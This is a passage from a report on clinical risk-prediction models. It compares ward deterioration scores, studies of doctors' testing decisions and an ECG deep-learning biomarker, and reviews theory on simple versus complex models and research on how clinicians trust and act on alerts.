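| NEWS (points added by hand) | 0.829 | 51,491 | 11,238 |
| Rothman Index (proprietary) | 0.828 | 29,036 | 7,927 |
| Epic Deterioration Index (proprietary) | 0.808 | 37,996 | 8,967 |
| MEWS (an older points score) | 0.757 | 60,547 | 10,828 |

eCARTv5 caught 1,473 more deteriorations than NEWS with 4,809 fewer alerts. If nine false alerts are as bad as one missed deterioration, its advantage is worth about six true positives per 1,000 stays, three times the loss in the constrained example above. A hospital that chose NEWS because nurses can predict what it will do would be paying a substantial price.

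On these figures, choosing NEWS over the other two proprietary scores would not reduce accuracy. Neither had a higher AUC than NEWS, which needs no computer, so opacity alone did not make a score more accurate.

There are reasons to be cautious about both results. The study's listed affiliations include AgileMD, the company behind eCARTv5. The Epic and Rothman scores also ran live during the study, while the researchers calculated the others afterwards. If staff saw a high Epic score and acted in time, the patient might never have deteriorated, and the score would have looked wrong. Edelson and colleagues find it reassuring that results were similar at hospitals with and without mobile alerts. However, in two of three earlier studies by other groups, the Epic score appeared to do better than NEWS.

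The outcome is also a problem because it includes transfer to intensive care, which is a doctor's decision. A complex model may gain some of its accuracy by learning when doctors tend to transfer patients. But eCARTv5 also did best at predicting death alone, so this can't explain its whole lead.

The comparison also does not isolate the accuracy lost through simplicity, because eCARTv5 has dozens of inputs that NEWS lacks. According to Edelson and colleagues, two of its most heavily weighted inputs are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours, and none of the other scores uses either. Both would be easy to add to a points table.

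A fairer test might compare eCARTv5 with its predecessor, a logistic regression. In the earlier comparison by Churpek and colleagues, the logistic version had an AUC of 0.775, barely above that of NEWS. eCARTv5's lead varied widely between health systems.

| Health system | eCARTv5 | Logistic version | NEWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.861 | 0.789 | 0.775 |
| Second | 0.872 | 0.754 | 0.808 |
| Third | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.744 |

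In the third system, which supplied more than half of the admissions, the logistic version did slightly better than eCARTv5. Staff there seem to have recorded breathing rates less often, so eCARTv5 may have lacked one of its most important inputs. The figure may instead be a mistake, since it is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that eCARTv5 had the highest AUC in every hospital. In the second system the logistic version did worse than NEWS, so even a fairly simple learned score can do worse than a hand-built one.

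Higher accuracy matters only if it changes what happens to patients. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* describes a 2023 evaluation in which NEWS2 equalled or beat 36 other warning scores in 120 of 123 patient groups. It also relays a suggestion that predicting deaths within 24 hours more accurately would add little clinical value, and that effort would be better spent on ease of use. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* cites a review that found only one trial of a warning score that randomised individual patients, and that trial showed no significant difference in transfers to intensive care. The same paper studied the Epic score in use. Edelson and colleagues summarise its result as fewer escalations of care among patients who crossed the alert threshold, which would mean that the score helped despite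 having one of the lowest AUCs in the table.

### What doctors' simpler reasoning missed

A comparison with doctors' judgement gives stronger evidence that simplicity can lead to deaths. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to a leading US hospital. They trained a model with 16,405 inputs to predict whether testing a patient would reveal a blocked heart artery. Testing meant either a stress test or catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into the arteries.

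Doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. About 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, mostly because the patients were at low risk. Doctors tested only 38% of the patients in the highest-risk group. Among the untested patients in the top tenth of the risk scale, 15.6% had a major cardiac event or died within 30 days, far above the 2% risk at which clinical guidelines call for doctors to consider testing.

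The doctors often knew something that the model didn't. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) to the model, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had an ECG. The original model's predictions implied ten times as many blockages as doctors had found, which is implausible. So the researchers judged the doctors by what happened to their patients instead of by the model's predictions.

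The study also used a natural experiment. Some emergency shifts test more patients than others, and which shift a patient gets depends largely on when they arrive. More testing made no significant difference to patients on average. But for those at the highest predicted risk, arriving on one of the highest-testing shifts cut deaths over the next year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third.

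To find out why doctors missed these patients, the researchers fitted a series of linear models, each limited to a set number of inputs. A model with 49 inputs best matched the doctors' decisions, but one with 224 best predicted the test results. The extra risk that only the larger model detected had almost no effect on whom doctors tested, though it predicted which tests would lead to treatment. Doctors weighed most of the 49 inputs sensibly, but they gave too much weight to chest pain, the textbook symptom.

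This is evidence against models with too few inputs, but not against readable models. The model with 224 inputs was still a weighted sum, so anyone could have looked up each weight, though reading them all would have taken patience. Many of the inputs had such small effects that a reviewer might delete them as noise, but together they identified patients whom doctors had overlooked.

The study covers only one hospital, and its estimate of the effect on deaths depends on patients being similar across shifts, which the recorded data broadly support. In national insurance records of 4.4 million visits, the researchers again found both excessive and missed testing, but they couldn't repeat the natural experiment there.

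### A pattern that nobody expected

Some patterns that models learn are surprising because medical researchers haven't discovered them yet. *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* (Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained on ECGs from a region of Sweden, linked to death certificates. An implanted defibrillator can prevent many sudden cardiac deaths, but doctors have trouble predicting who needs one. They usually rely on the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat.

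The researchers set aside 40% of the patients before any analysis and didn't touch their data until *Nature* had provisionally accepted the paper. On these patients, the network's AUC for sudden cardiac death within a year was 0.872, compared with 0.697 for a standard cardiovascular risk score. The network labelled 2.2% of the ECGs as high-risk, and that group had a death rate of 7.0% a year, compared with 4.6% among patients with a low ejection fraction. Ejection fraction had not flagged 86.1% of the high-risk group.

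A second network, which generates artificial ECGs, then showed that the first was detecting a change in the shape of the wave in high-risk recordings. The change is easy to see, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had described it before. A designer who had allowed only established ECG measurements as inputs would have excluded this change.

Without retraining, the network predicted dangerous heart rhythms in US patients with an AUC of 0.822. In a Taiwanese hospital, its AUC was 0.767 for cardiac arrests caused by such rhythms, but only 0.582 for arrests with other causes, such as lung disease. The lower AUC is reassuring, because a network that had merely learned to recognise frail people should have predicted both kinds of arrest.

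The pattern is a sound predictor, but the medical mechanism that Obermeyer and colleagues propose for it has had only preliminary testing. High-risk patients who had defibrillators were 54.4% less likely to die than expected, but doctors chose who got the devices, and no trial has randomised patients with this wave shape.

*Prognostic Significance and Associations of Neural Network–Derived Electrocardiographic Features* provides weaker support from another set of ECGs. It sorted patients into three groups using 5,120 features that a network had learned for other purposes. One group had 20% higher long-term mortality than another after adjustment for known factors, and a higher risk of death in all five outside cohorts. A doctor has much less to examine in a grouping based on thousands of features than in a visible change in a wave.

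### Why a simple model may do just as well

Rudin has worked with Semenova and others on a mathematical basis for her claim that making a model readable may not reduce its accuracy. They call the models that are almost as accurate as the best one the Rashomon set. If the best model's loss is 0.200 and the tolerance is 0.005, the set contains every model with a loss of up to 0.205. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that, under certain assumptions, a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model.

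Illness prediction problems often have large Rashomon sets, meaning many models that are about equally accurate, because the outcomes are noisy. Two patients with identical records can fare differently. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) describes how this noise leads to simple models.

1. Noise makes a model's measured loss vary more from one sample of patients to the next.
2. A complex model can then easily fit accidents of the training sample, and it does worse on new patients.
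3. Analysts respond by choosing from a simpler class of models.
4. In that simpler class, a larger share of the models perform nearly as well as the best one.

Finally, if the set of good models is large enough to contain a cluster of similar models, one of them is likely to be simpler than the rest, much as a complicated curve usually has a simpler curve close to it. Having many good models, which made individual predictions arbitrary in the previous section, therefore also lets designers choose a simple one.

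*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) states two conditions for the claim. There must be enough noise to produce many good models, and the simple class must be able to approximate the complex one sufficiently well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a case where the claim can fail, in which a complicated formula determines every outcome without noise.

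The claim has held up well for tables of ordinary clinical measurements. The additive model matched the best alternatives on pneumonia and readmission, and constraints caused no measurable loss of accuracy on prostate cancer. The ward scores are less clear evidence. NEWS was less accurate than eCARTv5, but experts set its points by hand and gave it far fewer inputs, whereas the theory is about models trained on the same data. An additive model with all 97 of eCARTv5's inputs would be a proper test.

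The ECG network shows a different limitation, which is that a theorem that a simple model exists doesn't provide a way to find it. Sudden death is a very noisy outcome, since about 93% of even the high-risk group did not die that way within the year. But a simple formula built on the established ECG measurements couldn't have approximated the network, because those measurements didn't include the important wave shape. Now that researchers can see the shape, they could measure it and put it in a simple score, but a complex model had to find it first.

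The tolerance also deserves more scrutiny than it gets. In the example with the rare heart condition, the edited model's AUC was within 0.008 of the original's. A researcher might well count the two models as equally good, though the edited one missed every death in the group.

### Telling a discovery from an artefact

A team that finds a surprising pattern can test it on patients from other hospitals. A pattern that comes from one hospital's scanner or record-keeping should disappear there. A pattern that comes from treatment may remain, because hospitals often treat similar patients in the same way. The asthma rule might have passed this test almost anywhere in the United States. The test is therefore most informative where care differs, as it does between Sweden, California and Taiwan.

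Data from later years help for similar reasons. eCARTv5's AUC was 0.828 on admissions from 2023 and 2024, almost the same as the 0.834 on older records. The best years for checking a single suspect pattern are those after a change in treatment. If doctors stop giving a group of patients special care and the group's low death rate persists, the care probably wasn't the cause.

Researchers can also check whether the pattern predicts an outcome it shouldn't, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with cardiac arrests from other causes. This takes little extra work and requires no new patients, but they have to think of a suitable outcome.

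Causal analysis is used to estimate what would have happened under different care. The simplest version compares treated and untreated patients who are otherwise alike. It fails if doctors chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer's ECG results show how much can be missing. Their comparison of patients across shifts avoids some of this problem because arrival times have little to do with how ill a patient is. It provides no evidence about patients whom no shift would have tested.

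Trials give the most direct answer, as London argued. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour cluster randomised trials, which randomly assign caregivers to have the model or not, then compare their patients' outcomes. A trial could test a particular pattern by giving some hospitals the original model and others the edited one. But testing the asthma rule this way would have been unethical.

Trials also have to be very large when the pattern is rare. Suppose that flagging patients with the rare heart condition would halve their death rate, from 40% to 20%. A trial would need about 80 of these patients in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 25 per 10,000 admissions, finding 160 of them would take about 64,000 admissions, and more if the trial randomised whole hospitals. If the researchers instead compared deaths among all patients, the death rate would fall only from 5%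 to 4.95%, and they would need about three million patients in each arm.

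## How clinicians weigh predictability when they accept or ignore a score

Net benefit is calculated as if staff treat every patient above the threshold and nobody below it, but clinicians ignore some scores and overrule others. A hospital might therefore gain from a slightly less accurate model if its staff were more willing to use it or better at spotting its mistakes. Willingness alone isn't enough, because a doctor who follows every recommendation catches none of the model's errors.

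### Two neurologists and 32 sets of dementia rules

In one of the oldest and most direct experiments on this question, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (*Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, 1997) used 315 patient records to learn rules for detecting early dementia. The records contained answers to two standard tests of memory and reasoning, along with age, sex and years of education. Doctors usually add up the mistakes and compare the total with a threshold. The learned rules were more accurate than this method, but some of them treated a wrong answer as a sign of health. For example, one rule classified people as normal if they had more than five years of education and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street.

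The researchers then added monotonic constraints, so that the program could count a mistake only as evidence of impairment, and the likelihood of impairment had to rise with age and fall with education. Over 50 random splits of the data, the rules were 90.7% accurate with the constraints and 90.6% without them. Unconstrained lists had an average of 4.65 conditions, of which 2.13 broke the constraints.

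Removing these conditions did not reduce accuracy because the program often had several equally informative ones to choose from, another example of predictive multiplicity. In earlier work, Murphy and Pazzani had found more than 25,000 decision trees that fitted the same 20 training examples.

When the researchers reversed all the constraints, accuracy fell significantly, by about 2.5 points to 88.1%. This suggests that the original directions were right, but the fall was small enough that a team looking only at accuracy could easily have missed that its constraints were reversed.

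Two neurologists then rated, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to follow each of 32 lists of rules when screening patients. Half of the lists were constrained.

| Neurologist | Average rating, constrained rules | Average rating, unconstrained rules |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the project | 5.56 | 3.25 |
| Not involved in the project | 2.38 | 0.25 |

The neurologist on the project knew the aim was to produce understandable rules, which may have influenced the ratings. The other neurologist didn't know the aim but preferred the constrained rules by almost the same margin. Both neurologists' ratings correlated more strongly with the number of violations (0.43 and 0.62 in magnitude) than with the number of conditions (0.21 and 0.02). But all the lists were short, so the experiment doesn't show how the neurologists would have reacted to a list of 30 conditions.

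A rating of 2.38 out of 10 is still low. The outside neurologist found the constrained rules less objectionable but wasn't willing to use them. One published rule, which may help explain why, classifies anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, however badly they do on the tests. It satisfies every constraint, but few doctors would accept it.

In 2001 the team added a second dataset, on the risk of intellectual disability. *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* reports that the constrained rules were again at least as accurate, and that experts were on average more willing to use them. In both studies the experts could read the whole rule. When Vallon and colleagues instead showed clinicians charts of individual predictions, the clinicians chose the constrained model about as often as they would have by chance.

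### Judging a score by whether it agrees

Clinicians on a ward see a score for a patient they have already assessed. CONCERN, a system that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, learns from nurses' records. When nurses are worried about a patient, they tend to check on them more often and write different things about them, so the model uses the frequency of checks and the wording of notes as warning signs. It marks each patient with a green, yellow or red circle.

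For *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2022), Schwartz, George and colleagues interviewed eight nurses, eight doctors and a physician assistant who had used CONCERN for one to six months. The clinicians judged its accuracy mainly by comparing it with their own impression of the patient, and trusted it more when the two agreed than when they differed. One nurse said she would trust the system less if it showed a green circle for a patient she was worried about. Nobody asked for an accuracy figure, but when the interviewer raised the idea, clinicians said one would help.

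Disagreeing with the score mattered less to clinicians who treated it as one piece of information among many. Some had also begun to work out when it was likely to be wrong. One doctor traced a misleading yellow circle to staff making many record entries for unrelated reasons. A nurse doubted that the frequency of notes was informative, since she wrote one per shift whatever happened. Others pointed out that records fall behind in an emergency because staff are too busy to type.

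Schwartz and colleagues used a theory of trust that defines perceived understandability as a person's sense that they can predict what a system will do, which is close to what this report means by predictability. However, the clinicians talked mostly about explanations, such as which phrases the model looks for or why a patient's circle had turned yellow. The researchers didn't test whether anyone could predict the colour of a circle.

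Some nurses said they had changed, or would change, what they recorded to make the score match their own view of the patient. This could increase agreement between nurses and the score without making the score better at finding patients whom nurses had overlooked. It could also change the model's performance, because the model learned from records that nurses wrote without trying to influence it.

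The clinicians may have held back some criticism because they knew the interviewer was on the CONCERN team. Fourteen of the 17 came from one hospital, and none worked in intensive care.

### Why a score has to disagree

If clinicians trust a score because it matches their own judgement, they may favour one that adds no new information. In an invented example, 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients deteriorate, and doctors recognise 70 of them without a score. The hospital can choose between two scores that each flag 70 of the 100.

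| Patients who deteriorate | Score X | Score Y |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised by doctors and flagged | 70 | 50 |
| Recognised by doctors only | 0 | 20 |
| Flagged by the score only | 0 | 20 |
| Neither recognised nor flagged | 30 | 10 |

With score X, doctors still find only 70 patients, however much they trust it. They could find up to 90 with score Y, but only if they act on flags for patients they aren't worried about. Y also gives low scores to 20 patients the doctors rightly consider ill, the kind of disagreement that made the CONCERN nurse distrustful.

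The doctors' distrust might be reasonable. Suppose Y also flags 60 stable patients who don't worry the doctors. Then only 20 of its 80 unexpected flags are correct, and a doctor who investigates a few of them will probably conclude that the score is unreliable.

A score can agree with clinicians because the model behind it has learned from their behaviour. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the Epic Sepsis Model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These percentages appear to be AUCs, which would make 53% barely better than guessing. The commentary concludes that the model had learned clinicians' suspicion instead of physiology.

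CONCERN deliberately uses nurses' suspicion. When the circle turns red for a patient who already worries the nurse, it may partly reflect the worry she has just recorded, so the agreement isn't independent evidence that the score is accurate. But a nurse said that a red circle could still support her case for intervention, and it could also alert a night-shift doctor who has never met the patient.

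A designer who wants fewer surprises doesn't have to reward agreement in every case. Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability*, propose a measure called relative accuracy:

relative accuracy = cases both the protocol and the model get right / cases the protocol gets right

Relative accuracy has the same form as the compatibility score for model updates, with a clinical protocol in place of the old model. A model loses points for mistakes that the protocol would have avoided, but not for disagreeing where the protocol is wrong. If the doctors' judgement were the protocol for the 100 patients who deteriorate in the example, X would have a relative accuracy of 1 and Y would have 50/70, or 0.71. A score that flagged all 70 recognised patients and 20 others would also get 1, although it would be far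 more useful than X.

Sirocchi and colleagues tested the measure on 768 women in a diabetes dataset, using two simple rules about body mass index and blood glucose as the protocol. They trained one neural network with a heavier penalty for mistakes on cases the rules got right. It performed comparably overall to an ordinary network and had higher relative accuracy. They didn't ask clinicians whether they would notice the difference or prefer the network trained with the heavier penalty.

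### Learning how a sepsis alert behaves

Clinicians who use a system for longer can learn from how it behaves. According to the AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, Johns Hopkins and the company Bayesian Health developed the sepsis alert TREWS. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 doctors and nurses at a 285-bed community hospital that had used TREWS for at least six months.

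None of the 20 clinicians fully understood the model. Some thought it compared each measurement with a fixed limit, as the hospital's previous alert had done. They still used it, and said they had learned how it behaved by watching it in different situations and with different types of patient. Colleagues' recommendations and published studies also increased their trust. They had little time to examine the screens showing which inputs had influenced an alert, and they didn't think understanding the logic in a particular case would change their decisions.

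These clinicians were therefore relying on something closer to predictability than to explanation. But the interviews recorded only how well they felt they knew the system. A doctor can believe an alert is reliable for patients after surgery just because it was right about the last three.

Clinicians' dislike of the hospital's previous alert shows that predictable output isn't enough. The alert fired when a patient had at least two signs of inflammation and one sign of organ dysfunction, so anyone who knew this simple rule could predict exactly when it would fire. But clinicians found it imprecise, and it kept alerting them about the same patients after they had made a diagnosis. One doctor complained that it prompted for another lactate test every time anyone opened the chart. All the clinicians interviewed preferred TREWS, although they understood it less well.

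At clinicians' request, the TREWS designers also made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before it fired, so that the alerts would be easier to check. An earlier alert might have given staff more time to treat the patient, but they would have had nothing to see at the bedside. Henry and colleagues think the wait probably increased trust, but they don't report how much it delayed treatment.

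Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared. Their answers included evidence from trials and the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who later proved to have sepsis. Disagreeing with a score can therefore build trust in it if the score turns out to be right. But clinicians can't easily learn this way safely, because a patient may suffer if the doctor ignores a correct alert. If the doctor instead treats the patient, who then recovers, nobody may ever know whether the alert was correct.

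The hospital was probably an unusually favourable setting. Clinicians could influence the design and adjust the alert's sensitivity, and the previous alert was easy to improve on. The study's listed affiliations also include Bayesian Health.

### What preference experiments have measured

Neither the neurologists nor the interviewed clinicians had to give up any accuracy to get a model they preferred. Many experiments on trust also study explanations rather than predictability. Schwartz and colleagues describe one by Diprose and colleagues in which physicians trusted a model more when they understood its logic and could explain it. A physician might understand why one patient's score was 12% without being able to predict the next patient's score.

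The dementia ratings come closer to measuring predictability, because they show how experts reacted to effects in the wrong direction, one of the four kinds of erratic behaviour. But Pazzani and colleagues didn't ask the neurologists to predict what a rule would do.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give doctors a patient's details, ask them whether the score will be above the threshold and whether it will be right, and then compare their answers with the actual score and the patient's outcome. The doctors would have to do better than a simple guess, because if 90% of patients score below the threshold, someone who always answers "below" will be right 90% of the time without knowing anything about the model.

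The closest evidence to a price for predictability comes from people who aren't clinicians. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, recruited 577 US adults, who each watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool got one, three or five wrong, with the errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

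People bid an average of 27 cents to use the tool after seeing it make one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rates they had seen, each use would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents respectively. Bids fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20, so people responded to accuracy much less than these values would justify.

Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce bids more than errors on hard ones, because surprising errors might make the tool seem unpredictable. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In a questionnaire, however, people who had seen easy errors lowered their opinion of AI's usefulness significantly more. If the researchers had used only the questionnaire, they might have concluded that the surprising errors also affected people's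 decisions.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters both whether a tool's abilities match what people expect and how clearly people can see those abilities. Calculators have very unusual abilities by human standards, but people know what they can and can't do. Errors confined to the simplest diagrams are unexpected but easy to notice. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers thought of it afterwards, and the experiment didn't vary how easy the pattern was to learn.

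Monotonic constraints make a clinical score match clinicians' expectations, but they don't necessarily make its mistakes easy to recognise. A constrained model with hundreds of trees might always predict a higher risk when creatinine is higher and still be wrong about patients who have nothing obvious in common.

### Mistakes that follow a simple pattern

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, who also tested how model updates affect people, studied how easily people learn when a model is wrong in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019). They define a model's error boundary as a function that gives, for each input, whether the model's answer is correct. The decision boundary instead separates the patients a model flags from those it doesn't, so a doctor might know exactly when an alert will fire without knowing which alerts are false.

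They consider three properties that could make an error boundary harder to learn.

1. The boundary can be complicated. A model that fails for young patients with low blood pressure has a simpler boundary than one that also fails for older patients with high blood pressure.
2. The boundary can be inconsistent. A model might fail for 90% of young patients with low blood pressure and be right about the rest.
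3. There can be many features to consider. Someone looking for a pattern among ten features has far more possibilities to rule out than someone looking among three.

Each version of the experiment had 25 participants, all workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. In each round, a worker could accept Marvin's answer or press a button to get the correct one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. Workers couldn't learn the random rule that determined which objects were defective, so they could earn money only by working out when Marvin was wrong.

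With these payoffs, a worker who can't tell good answers from bad ones should accept only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time, since 0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0. The following calculation applies the same payoffs to four invented models. The first is wrong about all small circles, which make up 20% of the objects, and right about everything else.

| Model's errors | Accuracy | Best strategy | Earnings over 100 rounds |
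|---|---|---|---|
| All on small circles | 80% | Accept except for small circles | $3.20 |
| At random | 85% | Accept every answer | $1.00 |
| At random | 90% | Accept every answer | $2.00 |
| At random | 96% | Accept every answer | $3.20 |

A model with random errors has to be 96% accurate to be worth as much as an 80% accurate model whose errors follow a known pattern. Extra accuracy can also be worthless if it makes errors less consistent. If the 80% accurate model, which is wrong only about the 20 small circles, got 2 of them right, its accuracy would rise to 82%. But workers should still reject its answer for every small circle, so their earnings would stay the same, and the pattern would be harder to learn.

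In the experiment, workers moved closer to the best strategy over the rounds. One worker, whose version of Marvin was wrong about small circles, first learned to distrust small red circles, then made the same mistake with small blue ones. She made most of her wrong decisions before about round 45, after which she realised that colour didn't matter. Teams earned more when the error boundary was simpler, and generally less when workers could see more features. Bansal and colleagues also report that consistent boundaries helped people learn.

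The results may make learning look easier than it is. To remove careless participants, the researchers left out the quarter of workers who performed worst, some of whom may have been trying hard and failing. The correct answer was also always freely available, whereas a doctor who overrules a score has to spend time on the patient and may still be wrong.

Doctors get much slower and less reliable feedback than the workers, who found out after every round whether they were right. A doctor may never hear what happened to a patient after discharge. Errors can also be rare. If a score fails for a group that makes up 1 in 200 patients, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day will see one of them about every ten working days, and will probably not remember them as a group.

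The pneumonia model that learned to treat asthma as protective made its most dangerous errors in a very simple pattern, underestimating the risk to patients with asthma. Doctors who knew this could have overruled the model for every such patient. But if they had needed to learn the pattern from experience, as the workers did, they would have learned it by sending asthmatics home. Designers therefore have a reason to look for such patterns beforehand and tell doctors about them.

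A pattern can also be simple for the designer but invisible to the clinician. Bansal and colleagues point out that people and models may use different features, so patients who look alike to a doctor may be quite different to the model. Han (2026), in *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that users learned with practice when a translation system was likely to be wrong, mainly by noticing errors on the surface of the text. A wrong risk score has no surface clue like the strange phrase that may appear in a wrong translation.

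It is uncertain how far this applies to clinicians. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little earlier research has compared patterns of AI errors.

### Following a familiar score when it is wrong

People who are used to a score may stop checking it. Suppose a doctor alone makes the right decision for 850 of 1,000 patients. The score disagrees with the doctor on 150 patients and is right on 90 of them.

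| What the doctor does about disagreements | Right decisions per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Always keeps their own decision | 850 |
| Always follows the score | 880 |
| Follows the score in 80% of cases where it is right and 20% where it is wrong | 910 |

Always trusting the score is better than always ignoring it, but the doctor does best by knowing when it is wrong. If the hospital's patients or records change so that the score is right in only 40 of the 150 disagreements, a doctor who always follows it will make 780 correct decisions, 70 fewer than with no score.

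There is evidence that clinicians follow bad advice. In an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, cited by Schwartz and colleagues, clinicians trusted incorrect recommendations, and simply adding explanations wasn't enough to fix this. The safety tests of the AI Clinician measured how often it recommended unsafe doses, but the danger to patients also depends on how often doctors would follow those recommendations.

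Several clinicians who used TREWS feared that colleagues would follow a tool instead of assessing patients themselves, and one said they had already seen this happen. Schwartz and colleagues saw no sign of it among CONCERN users, but interviews are a poor way to detect it, because people who follow a wrong score without noticing can't report having done so. Some CONCERN users also expected to rely on a score more at night, when they would be least able to recognise a mistake because they had more patients and knew them less well.

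Understanding a tool better doesn't necessarily help people catch its mistakes. *From Use to Oversight* describes an experiment in which 48 people wrote cover letters with an AI assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Some participants read about how the system worked, and others read about what it did. Those who read about how it worked understood the system better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. They may have become less watchful because they felt they knew the tool.

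The design would suit a hospital simulation, although the participants were not clinicians and a grammatical mistake in a cover letter is much less serious than a wrong dose. Researchers could let doctors become familiar with a score, then include a few simulated patients for whom it is badly wrong, and count how many doctors overrule it. Comparing an erratic model with a constrained one would show whether predictability makes doctors better at catching errors or just more trusting.

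Asking doctors to record a decision before they see the score, as Jia and colleagues proposed for sepsis treatment, would make disagreements visible. It would also take time, and the clinicians using TREWS were already short of it.

### From opinions to actions to patients

Clinicians sometimes act on a score they say they don't trust. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in which emergency physicians who didn't trust a model's output said they still watched the patient more closely. A hospital that counted only the recommendations physicians followed would have missed this effect.

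Response rates give some evidence of how clinicians treat alerts. Henry and colleagues report that most systems get responses to only 6% to 45% of alerts, or need dedicated staff to deal with them. At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023. Clinicians responded far more often to TREWS, entering an assessment for 89% of its 31,591 alerts across five hospitals, including 73% within three hours.

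Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed, or about 10,700 patients if each alert concerned a different person. They therefore kept responding to a system they judged to be wrong more often than right. The 38% isn't an independent measure of accuracy, because an alert that a clinician wrongly accepted would count as a success for both the clinician and the system.

The evidence about patient outcomes is weaker. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* reports that mortality fell 18.2% among patients whose clinicians responded promptly, and that antibiotics started 1.85 hours sooner.

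Clinicians weren't randomly assigned to respond quickly or slowly, so the alerts may not explain the whole difference. Clinicians may have responded faster to patients whose sepsis was obvious. Staff who were too busy to answer an alert may also have been too busy to give other care on time.

Most research on these systems doesn't measure results in real care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies, and only three did. One of the three was a single-centre trial in Thailand that randomised groups of patients. In the group with the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. This is stronger evidence that the alert changed what clinicians did, though faster antibiotics don't guarantee that more patients survive.

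The trial compared an alert with usual care, so it can't show whether a more predictable alert would have worked better. Comparing TREWS with the Epic model can't show this either. The two models differ in their training data, their definitions of sepsis and the support hospitals gave them, and nobody has measured how well clinicians could predict either model's errors.
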